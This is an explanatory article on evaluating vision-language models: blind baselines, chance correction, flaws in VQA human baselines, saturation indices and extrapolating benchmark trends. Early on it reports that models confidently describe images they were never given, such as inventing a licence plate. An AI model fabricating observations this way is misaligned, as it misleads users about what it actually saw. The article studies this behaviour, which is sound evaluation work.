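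The researchers removed the images but kept the prompts the same, so the models were still told to answer from an image. The models often described pictures that did not exist, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked for the licence plate number in a missing photograph, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

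To compare benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image.

The average for each model was between 70% and 80%, and the averages for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The researchers also say that for every model on every benchmark, blind accuracy was greater than the accuracy that images added. Counts from a later experiment in the same paper don't fit this claim. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32.2%) blind and scored 68.8% with images, so the images added 36.6 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

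The paper's most striking result comes from a modern version of the question-only network of 2015. The team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the large models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the questions must contain patterns that predict the answers. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a system can read an X-ray.

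Blind scores also depend on the prompt. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues compared. They suggest that a model draws on more hidden cues when it answers as if an image were there, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. The extra sentence may simply make the model more cautious. Either way, explicitly asking a model to guess can make the blind baseline too low.

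### Correcting for chance

The mirage score includes lucky guesses made without the image. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right. If a model scores 80% with the image and guesses without it, its mirage score is 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31, even though it has learned nothing from the question. On yes/no questions, such as those the team took from VQA-RAD, the same model would get 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63. Benchmarks with fewer options therefore look more vulnerable than they are.

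A better comparison subtracts the chance score from both accuracies:

corrected share = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance).

In both examples the result is zero, as it should be. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use this measure under the name "chance-corrected blind retention". *Mirage* gives enough counts to work it out for three models on three benchmarks, with chance at 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two. Each cell shows the mirage score followed by the corrected share:

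| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.73 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.55 → 0.35 | 0.49 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.25 |

The correction makes the finding smaller, but between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the accuracy above chance was still achievable without the image.

The correction can also change how benchmarks compare with one another, as Ye and colleagues found when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. These are their results on multiple-choice questions:

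| Benchmark | With image (%) | Blind (%) | Chance (%) | Plain ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

MathVerse and BLINK look almost equally easy to answer without the image by the plain ratio. After the correction, the blind share is more than twice as large on MathVerse as on BLINK.

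MMStar is a 2024 benchmark of 1,500 questions selected because answering them requires the image. The model's blind score on it was no better than chance, so the plain ratio of 0.47 does not mean that the selection half failed. This is encouraging for MMStar, although a small model is a weak test. MMMU-Pro also excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet the three larger models in *Mirage* still got 45% to 50% of its questions right without the images. Such a filter removes only questions that the models used for filtering could answer, and later models may know more or may have seen the questions in training.

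The corrected share becomes meaningless when accuracy with the image is close to chance. One model in the same study scored 29.4% with the image against a chance level of 26.8%, and its corrected share was −2.4, with a margin of error from about −18 to 6.5. The corrected share also depends on choosing the right chance level. For HallusionBench, a test with yes/no answers, the share is 0.79 if researchers assume that guessing scores 0% and −0.26 if they assume 50%.

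Other 2026 studies found very different rates of correct answers without the images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) ran 28 models on 1,116 science questions and found that average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% when the images were removed. The models' answers mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of cases. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the benchmark's basic questions, which left no sizeable group of questions that they could answer from text alone. These results mean that the high figures in *Mirage* don't apply to image benchmarks in general. They don't contradict *Mirage*, because the questions and most of the models were different.

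### Do models ignore the pictures they have?

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a person may expect a fire hydrant to be red and still look at it before answering. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and one of their experiments is good evidence that the models do.

The team removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. With the images restored, the three models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% on these, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of their correct answers must therefore have depended on the image.

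On the questions left in MicroVQA, the same models scored 15.4% to 23.2%, about what random guessing among five options would give. But the way questions were removed exaggerates the problem. Three systems guessing randomly and independently would remove 49% of a five-option test and 58% of a four-option test. The remaining questions are also ones the models guess wrong, so a model that can't make out the image and falls back on its usual guess will fail almost every time. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance.

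A more direct approach is to change the picture and check whether the answer changes with it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, testing seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Without any image, the models' accuracy dropped to near chance, so POPE passes the blind test. But when the researchers blacked out the object in photographs that contained it, the share of "yes" answers fell only from 93–99% to 67–94% across the models. Covering the whole area around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered the share to 44–84%. When the researchers used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, six of the models still said "yes" in 27–63% of cases.

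These models do use the picture, but they often rely on the scene as a whole rather than the object the question asks about. A baseball field makes a baseball glove likely even if no glove is visible. This is also a shortcut, and a blind baseline cannot detect it because the shortcut depends on the image.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image has a similar limitation, because a model that looks carefully can give the same correct answer as one that guesses well. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone doesn't show whether a model relied on a picture it had, and uses the similarity of the two answers as a proxy. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the threshold was a word-overlap score of 0.7, and the experiment did not test a wrong picture.

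Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing two images with the same question and scoring them together. One question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which is −1 in one version of the plot and 6 in the other. The model earns credit only if it gets both right, so a system that gives the same answer regardless of the picture scores zero. VQA v2 has similar pairs, but its usual score gives credit for each half separately.

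### When a gain survives subtraction

If a benchmark score and the blind score (the score without images) both rise by ten points over time, better guessing could explain the whole gain. Some of the gain is left after subtracting the rise in the blind score only if the score with images rose by more. Checking this requires a blind score from each period, ideally on the same questions and from a language model of the same generation.

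The VQA record comes close to meeting these conditions:

| System | Benchmark | With image (%) | Question only (%) | Difference | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 network | v1 | 57.75 | 50.39 | 7.4 | 0.15 |
| The 2015 network, retrained | v2 | 51.62 | 43.01 | 8.6 | 0.15 |
| MCB (2016) | v2 | 59.14 | 43.01 | 16.1 | 0.28 |
| UNITER, large version, as tested in 2021 | v2 | 73.58 | 43.59 | 30.0 | 0.53 |

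Between the last two rows, the score with images rose by 14.4 points and the blind score by 0.6, so nearly all of the gain depended on the images. The 2021 blind score comes from BERT, a much stronger language model than the 2016 network, yet BERT could guess few additional answers from the wording alone. The two studies used different sets of v2 questions and different training data, but a discrepancy of a point or two would not change the result. Making the same comparison for BEiT-3's 84.03% in 2022 would require a blind score from a similarly large model, which might guess better than BERT.

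From Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro, accuracy with images rose by 13 points on MMMU-Pro, 12 on MedXpertQA-MM and 5 on MicroVQA, while blind accuracy fell on all three. Subtracting blind accuracy therefore makes the gains larger. But blind accuracy can also fall because a newer model more often detects that the image is missing and declines to answer. Subtraction would then wrongly count an improvement in honesty as an improvement in vision.

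Subtraction can also err in the other direction. Suppose a blind score rises from 40% to 60% while the score with images rises from 70% to 80%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 20 because there are fewer questions left for the images to help with. The share seen stays at one half (30 of 60 points, then 20 of 40), so the system sees as well as before.

Even a gain that depends on the picture may not come from learning to see better. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, once with the diagrams and once without images, and then tested both versions with the diagrams. The version trained with diagrams gained 23.8 points over its starting score of 17.5%. The version trained without them gained 13.7 points, more than half as much. When tested without diagrams, that second version gained only 4.4 points, so most of its improvement would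 remain after subtracting the gain it made without images. It may have become better at geometry and so made better use of what it could already see. A larger model trained on blank grey images achieved 78% of the gain that training on real diagrams produced.

Visual skill can decline while the score rises. In two longer runs with real diagrams, the small model's geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. Over the same training, the share of paired plots in which it correctly read the coordinates of a named point fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The researchers had changed several training settings at once, so they could not tell which change caused the decline.

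## How saturation hides further progress

The best published score on VQA v2 stopped rising after 2022. This plateau could have at least three causes. The systems may have reached the ceiling, the highest score that the benchmark's answers and scoring rule allow in practice. They may still differ in ability, but by less than the test can measure. Or they may have stopped improving, which is the only one of these causes that would mean AI has stalled on the task.

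A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and the test no longer separates them reliably. If the top systems bunch together far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated but isn't saturated, and a new method might still raise scores.

### Flat curves in past benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public archive of published scores. They point out that the best score on a benchmark can stop rising because researchers lose interest in it. If nobody tests newer systems on the benchmark, the score stays the same however good those systems are.

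VQA v2 scores probably flattened partly because researchers lost interest in the benchmark. The community leaderboard has no entries after May 2023, so it provides no evidence of how later models would score.

Ott and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 1,079 curves of record scores from 654 benchmarks into three clusters by shape. Each curve had at least five entries over at least a year. Of these curves, 460 most resembled steady growth, 378 an early rise that levelled off, and 241 (about 22%) a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that progress on a task is over.

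Researchers have also declared a plateau on VQA v2 too early. Sheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that performance had "started to plateau" near the level of human agreement. The highest-scoring system in their chart was UNIMO, whose leaderboard entry scored 78.40%. By the end of 2022, the best score was almost six points higher.

The historical data have large gaps, though. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record-setting results, a rough estimate based on 14 such results in a sample of 365 papers. Missing records can make a steady rise look like a standstill followed by a jump, so they may account for some of the 241 bursts.

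Ott and colleagues also needed a way to compare gains on benchmarks with very different scales. They divided each gain by the total gain so far:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record).

They illustrate this with VQA v1. On the v1 scores given earlier, the record rose 8.3 points, from 58.2% to 66.5%, and MCB's 4.4-point jump was 53% of that rise. The measure works for finding the big jumps within one benchmark, but it cannot detect saturation, because the gains on any benchmark add up to 100% whether its latest record is at the ceiling or 30 points below. Ott and colleagues write that the best solution would be to work out a realistic floor and ceiling for each benchmark by hand, but that such figures don't exist for the vast majority.

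### Why the human baseline is not the ceiling

A system can score above the human baseline on VQA without seeing anything that people miss, because the scoring rule measures agreement with human annotators' answers. The baseline is therefore not a ceiling, though charts of VQA progress can make it look like one.

Suppose ten people answer the question "What is the cat sitting on?" Four write "couch", three "sofa", two "bench" and one "chair". A person's answer can match only those of the other nine, while a system's answer can match all ten:

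| Answer | People who gave it | Matches among the other nine | Mark for each person | Mark for a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| sofa | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| bench | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| chair | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

The average person scores (4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.67, while a system that always gives the most common answer scores 1.0. The people who answered "sofa" saw the furniture as well as those who answered "couch", but they lost a third of a mark for their choice of word.

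A system that gave the annotators' most common answer to every question would get the highest score the rule allows. No real system can do this, because it can't always predict whether a particular group of ten annotators will prefer "couch" or "sofa". The practical ceiling is somewhat lower, but still above the human baseline if systems can learn which words annotators usually choose.

On yes/no questions the highest possible score is 100% as long as all ten people answer "yes" or "no", because at least five of them must then agree and four matches already earn full marks. The human baseline for these questions is 95.48%, but human scores don't fall steadily as disagreement grows. If nine people say "yes" and one says "no", the average person earns 0.90. If they split eight to two, the average is 0.87. But if they split six to four or five to five, everyone matches at least three others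 and the average is 1.0, the same as when all ten agree.

The human baseline also varies from one set of questions to another. People scored 84.73% on the validation questions of Sheng and colleagues and 80.78% on test-dev. Systems did no better on the validation questions, which suggests that those questions were not easier. MoViE+MCAN scored 73.58% on test-dev and 73.51% on the validation questions, and the large version of UNITER scored 73.58% and 72.82%. Yan and colleagues report a human score of 78.69% on 1,000 validation questions, six points below the validation figure from Sheng and colleagues. That gap is larger than the standard error, which is at most about 1.3 points for a sample of that size.

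The teams may have calculated the score in different ways. For example, counting each person's own answer as a match would raise the human average in the couch example from 0.67 to 0.82. Whether AI has passed people on this benchmark depends on which human score is used. Systems passed the 80.78% figure in 2021, but even PaLI's record of 84.30% is below the 84.73% figure.

The first system to pass the lower figure had not reached the ceiling. Yan and colleagues sorted their 1,000 validation questions by the ability each one needed. Their system beat people overall (79.54% against 78.69%), but on the 74 questions that required reading text in the picture, it scored 52.03% and people scored 76.62%. Matching people on those questions alone would have added about 1.8 points to its overall score. The system could count a few objects but often failed when there were many small ones.

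Errors in the official answers make it harder to determine the highest achievable score. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) describes a VQA v2 question about what is flying in the sky. The system answered "kite" and got zero because the official answer was "kites", although all five people who checked the answer accepted it. The paper also found errors in the systems' favour. On VQA v2, 76 answers from a system that picks from a fixed list and 48 from a system that writes its own received an official mark of at least 90%, even though at least four of the five people rejected them. Both systems had trained on VQA v2, and people judged their answers more harshly overall than the official rule did. A system can therefore raise its score by learning the dataset's mistakes, and can lose points for correct answers.

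### Repeating a human experiment

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but their human baselines can also be wrong. The Visual7W benchmark, for example, includes "what", "where" and "when" questions with four options each. *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) reported a human score of 96.6%, so a system at 85% would have plenty of room to improve.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Human-level Performance of Visual Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with 12 people and 600 questions, 100 of each of six types. Two people answered each question. The researchers also gave the same questions to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images:

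| Question type | People (%) | GPT-4V (%) | GPT-4V's errors on questions that at least one person also got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 96.0 | 86 | 29 |
| who | 93.5 | 86 | 36 |
| why | 91.0 | 84 | 44 |
| how | 86.5 | 65 | 23 |
| where | 84.5 | 82 | 56 |
| when | 80.0 | 79 | 43 |

People averaged 88.6% over the six types. An earlier user study, *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017), reported nearly the same figure, 88.4%, with 1,000 questions and three workers per question.

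Zhou and colleagues then checked every answer that counted as wrong. They attributed three to carelessness and judged the rest reasonable. Most of the problems arose because the workers who wrote the wrong options saw the question and the right answer but not the photograph, so they sometimes wrote an option that also fits the picture. One question asks where a drink is, and its options include "in a glass" and "on the table", which are both true. Some official answers are wrong. One photograph shows at least seven kites, but the official answer is five, and no option gives the right number.

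Much of the gap could also come from how the two experiments measured human accuracy. Zhu and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers as the human answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged individuals' scores. If five people each independently have an 80% chance of picking the official answer, the majority picks it 94% of the time, close to the original score of 94.4% for "when" questions. This calculation overstates the benefit of voting, because people's errors in the replication were concentrated on ambiguous questions, and voting lowers the score when most people prefer the unofficial option.

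On "when" questions, GPT-4V's 79% is 15 points below the original baseline and one point below the new one. The original baseline makes the model look weak at these questions, with a lot of room for progress, but the new one suggests that it already does about as well as people, and that higher scores would partly depend on guessing which of two true options the benchmark's writers had in mind. With 100 questions per type, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Most "how" questions ask "how many", and people usually get them right, so the 21-point gap there mostly reflects GPT-4V's own mistakes rather than flaws in the questions.

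### A numerical index of saturation

Since human baselines are so unreliable, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave them out altogether. They measure saturation by how closely the top five systems bunch together compared with the uncertainty of their scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1, and the number of test questions *n*. Replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5.
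2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores, SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ].
3. Divide the difference by this standard error to get the normalised range, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index, exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the five systems have the same score, and it approaches 0 as their scores move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. A benchmark reaches 0.7 when the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked systems is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

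In an invented example, two models score 0.843 and 0.820 on 107,000 questions. The scores are close to the best and fifth-best VQA v2 scores in the earlier table, and the number of questions is about a quarter of the full test set. The effective size is √107,000 ≈ 327. The standard error is √[(0.1324 + 0.1476) / 327] ≈ 0.0293, so *R* = 0.023 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.79 and the index is exp(−0.62) ≈ 0.54. Akhtar and colleagues would call this moderate saturation.

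With all 107,000 questions in the formula, the standard error shrinks to 0.0016. The gap is then about 14 standard errors and the index is practically zero. The choice of exponent thus makes the difference between moderate saturation and none at all. (With an exponent of 0, which ignores the number of questions, the index would be 0.998.)

Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. As a result, the index no longer measures ordinary sampling error. A gap of 2.3 points on 107,000 questions is far too large to be luck, and even a gap of 0.4 points would be too large. The true sampling error is probably smaller still, because the formula treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions, when both answered the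 same ones. Sampling error therefore can't explain why the VQA v2 curve went flat. Noise in the official answers is a more likely explanation, and adding more questions of the same quality would not remove it.

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a state in which the top systems are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, but their index also has no independent estimate of the ceiling and uses the best score so far instead. Five systems that score between 28% and 30% on 1,000 questions would get an index of 0.97, so an index that high doesn't show whether systems are near the true ceiling or stuck well below it. The researchers acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and that the benchmark may later separate systems again.

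### Saturation in 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29, nearly half. Of those 29, 14 had very high saturation. They excluded benchmarks with images, so this proportion may not hold for visual tests such as VQA.

The ranking of the benchmarks is more dependable than the count of 29. When the researchers changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the new and old rankings correlated at 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they used the top three systems instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same category. A different exponent could therefore produce a very different share of saturated benchmarks from the same scores.

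Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those released within the past two years, 42.9% had a high saturation index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when the researchers considered all the properties together. They suggest that years of work on a fixed benchmark gradually bring the top scores closer together, but note that their data cannot establish the cause.

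The other consistent factor was the number of questions (*n*); larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result follows from the formula. If a benchmark had four times as many questions and the same scores, *R*² would double, and an index of 0.70 would fall to 0.49. Larger tests do separate systems better, but the strength of the link between size and saturation in these data depends on how the researchers built *n* into the index.

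Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that hiding test data does not prevent saturation. However, only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. VQA v2 is consistent with their conclusion, since its scores flattened even though its test answers were secret. Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice tests and tests with free answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

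Faults in the test itself can also cause a plateau. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI found that the automatic checks reject working solutions to many of the tasks that models often fail. The best scores on such a benchmark can stall well below 100% while the systems keep improving.

### What a saturated score is still evidence for

A saturated score sets a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A system that scores 84% on VQA v2 can answer most ordinary questions about everyday photographs, though shortcuts may account for part of its score. Two systems at 84% might still differ greatly on crowded scenes, technical diagrams or small print, because VQA v2 has few or no questions about them.

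The score also stops being useful for measuring the rate of progress. Suppose that faulty answers in a benchmark limit scores to 90%, and that each year's systems remove half of the remaining avoidable errors. A score that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 82.5%, 86.3% and 88.1%. The yearly gains fall from 15 points to less than two, although the systems remove the same share of avoidable errors every year. Progress also seems to slow if one assumes a ceiling of 100% and measures the drop in the total error rate, which is 38% in the first year but only 14% in the fourth. A real slowdown could produce much the same numbers, so nobody can distinguish it from steady progress using the scores without knowing the ceiling.

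The usual remedy is a harder test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead tries to get more information from the saturated test by examining how models solve the questions they all get right. It uses transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. The researchers simulated saturation using past results on benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they called a question saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict how well the newer models did on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated ones.

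The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Correct answers therefore still contain information about ability that the score leaves out. But the baseline is easy to beat, since new models are usually better than old ones. A fairer baseline would add the typical improvement per half-year to the older models' average. The method's advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

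The method failed in early 2025, when models changed most. That was when developers released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the method rated the five reasoning models of that period far too low, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other models. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. A forecaster who relied on this method would have missed a sudden jump in ability, the kind of change that a saturated benchmark hides.

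None of the benchmarks in that study involved images, and its method would not have helped with the VQA leaderboard of 2015 to 2022, because most systems on it chose a short answer from a fixed list and produced no reasoning to compare. The only way to find out how much the top systems from those years differed beyond their scores is to rerun them on harder questions.

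## Extending a short run of scores into the future

Forecasters often extrapolate from a benchmark's early scores by fitting a curve to them and extending it beyond the last observation. A common aim is to predict when the best system will reach the human baseline. By July 2017, VQA v2 had just enough history to try this. MCB had scored 62.27% and Up-Down 70.34%, and the human baseline was 80.78%.

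### Three curves

The simplest choice is a straight line:

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ + *bt*,

where *s*₀ is the first score and *b* is the number of points gained per year. The line assumes that a point is as easy to gain near the top of the scale as in the middle. This can't be true for long, because the line eventually passes 100%. The line through the two VQA v2 scores does so in December 2019.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, its formula is

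*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *kt*)),

where *p* is the score as a fraction, *a* sets the starting level and *k* the speed. The logit transformation turns this curve into a straight line:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *kt*.

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, the ratio of marks earned to marks lost. The curve assumes that the odds grow by the same factor every year. A factor of 1.5 raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 93.1%. Gains in points therefore shrink near the top even though the odds keep growing at the same rate.

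The third option is a logistic curve with a free ceiling:

*p*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *kt*)).

Here the forecaster estimates the ceiling *c* from the scores, along with *a* and *k*. This is more realistic for a benchmark whose faulty answers keep the achievable maximum below 100%, but it takes at least three scores to estimate three unknowns, and many more if the scores are noisy. Setting *c* at the human baseline instead would always produce a forecast that models never reach that baseline, because a logistic curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

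None of these curves comes from a theory of how AI systems improve, and a trend that is straight under one scoring rule can bend under another. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the system behind Up-Down's score and also reports a stricter measure, which gives credit only if the system earns full marks on both pictures paired with a question. A single network scored 63.15% by the usual rule and 34.66% by the stricter one. Suppose the usual score rose from 60% to 70% to 80%, and errors on the two pictures were independent. The stricter score would be the square of the usual one, rising from 36% to 49% to 64%, so the same progress would seem to speed up.

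### A forecast from July 2017

With two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a human baseline *h*, a straight line gives the remaining wait as

wait = (*h* − *s*₂) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × time between the scores.

Eckersley and Nasser date MCB's v2 score to 2 December 2016, when the paper on v2 appeared, and Up-Down's to 25 July 2017. The best score rose 8.07 points in those 235 days, leaving it 10.44 points below the human baseline. At that rate, closing the gap would take another 10.44 / 8.07 × 235 = 304 days, until May 2018.

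For the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the same formula works with logits in place of scores. The logits of 62.27%, 70.34% and 80.78% are 0.501, 0.864 and 1.436. This gives a wait of 371 days, ending on 31 July 2018.

MCB was not a new system in December 2016, however. Its own paper is dated 6 June 2016, which makes the interval 414 days and the forecasts much later:

| Date used for the first score | Straight line | Logit line |
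|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2016 (paper on v2) | May 2018 | About August 2018 |
| 6 June 2016 (paper on MCB) | January 2019 | May 2019 |

The system that Yan and colleagues describe passed the baseline in August 2021. All four forecasts were too early. They predicted waits of 10 to 21 months from July 2017, but the actual wait was 49 months.

Changing the date moves the forecast by eight or nine months, compared with two to four months for changing the curve. June 2016 is the better date for measuring technical progress, because researchers had from then until July 2017 to improve on MCB.

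MCB did not score its 62.27% on either date. In the December 2016 draft of their paper, Goyal and colleagues had paired the pictures for only about half of the training and validation questions, and MCB scored 55.35% on validation questions. The 62.27%, a test-standard score, must have come later. Someone who dated it to v2's full release in April 2017 would have drawn an even steeper line and predicted human-level performance before the end of 2017.

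The target was also less certain than the calculation suggests. A forecaster in 2017 might have used the v1 human baseline of 83.30%, which would have moved the earliest forecast from May to August 2018.

### Thirty networks against one

The bigger problem is that the two scores are not comparable. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), the paper that introduced Up-Down, states that the 70.34% comes from an ensemble of 30 models. Teney and colleagues report test-standard scores for the same design with and without the ensemble, and with two kinds of image features:

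| Image features | Single network (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 62.27 | 66.73 |
| Detected objects | 65.67 | 70.34 |

The single network with grid features has the same score as MCB to two decimal places, by coincidence. MCB's score probably also came from a single network, since Goyal and colleagues retrained it from public code. If so, the gain from one single network to another was only 3.40 points. Combining 30 networks added the other 4.67 points, or 58% of the apparent progress.

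All 30 networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. Teney and colleagues added up the networks' scores for each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Combining even two to five networks improved results significantly. The extrapolation requires another 4.67 points eight months later, but a team that has already combined its networks can't expect to gain that much by doing it again.

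With 65.67% as the second score, the forecasts change by years:

| Date used for the first score | Curve | From the ensemble score | From the single-network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2016 | Straight line | May 2018 | June 2020 |
| 2 December 2016 | Logit line | About August 2018 | December 2020 |
| 6 June 2016 | Straight line | January 2019 | August 2022 |
| 6 June 2016 | Logit line | May 2019 | August 2023 |

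The new forecasts fall on both sides of the actual date, August 2021. This is some evidence that ensembling was a major cause of the original error, but the method still isn't reliable. The four dates span more than three years, and they are very sensitive to small changes in the scores because the gain is the denominator of the formula. The first new forecast would move from June 2020 to August 2019 if the single network had scored one point higher, and to November 2021 if it had scored one point lower.

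The date of the ensemble score adds a smaller error. The Up-Down paper dates the test-server submission to 8 August 2017, two weeks after the date used above. Using the later date lengthens the interval and delays the earliest forecast by about a month.

### Why early scores cannot fix the ceiling

A free ceiling might seem to be the cure for forecasts that come too early, since it lets the curve level off below 100%. With two scores, however, any ceiling above the second one fits perfectly. Here are three logistic curves through 62.27% in December 2016 and 70.34% in July 2017:

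| Date | Ceiling 75% | Ceiling 85% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Late March 2017 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| July 2017 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| July 2018 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| July 2019 | 74.9 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| July 2021 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 95.8 |
| Reaches 80.78% | Never | February 2019 | July 2018 |

The lowest and highest curves are more than 20 points apart by July 2021, but they differ by only 0.8 points in March 2017, halfway between the two known scores. Even an absurdly high ceiling would lower the March value only to 66.2%. One additional score from March could therefore imply any ceiling from 75% upwards, depending on where it fell between 66.2% and 67.2%. Differences in ensemble size alone can change a score by several times that one-point range.

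More scores from the same months would help reveal a ceiling only if they came from comparable systems and were accurate to about a tenth of a point. A long stretch of shrinking gains is stronger evidence of a ceiling, but by then most of the rise is over. Even that can mislead, since gains also shrink when researchers lose interest in a benchmark.

Knowing the ceiling in advance would have corrected only part of the error in the 2017 forecast, because the starting rate of improvement was also wrong. The best score eventually reached 84.30%, so 85% was a reasonable guess for the ceiling. With that ceiling, the curve predicts 82.0% for July 2019, when the best ensemble on record scored 75.92%, and it reaches the human baseline two and a half years too early.

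The later VQA v2 scores don't follow a logistic curve. Such a curve is steepest at half its ceiling and slows after that. Since the ceiling can't exceed 100%, VQA v2 scores were past that point from the start, and the gains should have shrunk every year. Instead, the best score rose about twice as fast from January 2021 to August 2022 as it had in the previous three and a half years. Some of this speed-up arises because Up-Down's starting score came from a large ensemble, which raised it and made the earlier gains look smaller. Between single models, the score rose about 3 points a year from Up-Down to VinVL and about 4.5 from VinVL to BEiT-3, assuming that BEiT-3's score, which isn't labeled as single-model or ensemble, also comes from one model. This speed-up is smaller but still doesn't fit a logistic curve.

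Forecasts from short histories can also be much too late. In the yearly contest for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, systems made five guesses at the category of each picture. Eckersley and Nasser list the best error rates in the first two contests as 28.2% in August 2010 and 25.8% in October 2011. A trained person's error rate is 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). A straight line through the two contest results reaches that level in August 2021, and a logit line reaches it in 2029. A system passed it in 2015, with an error rate of about 4.5%.

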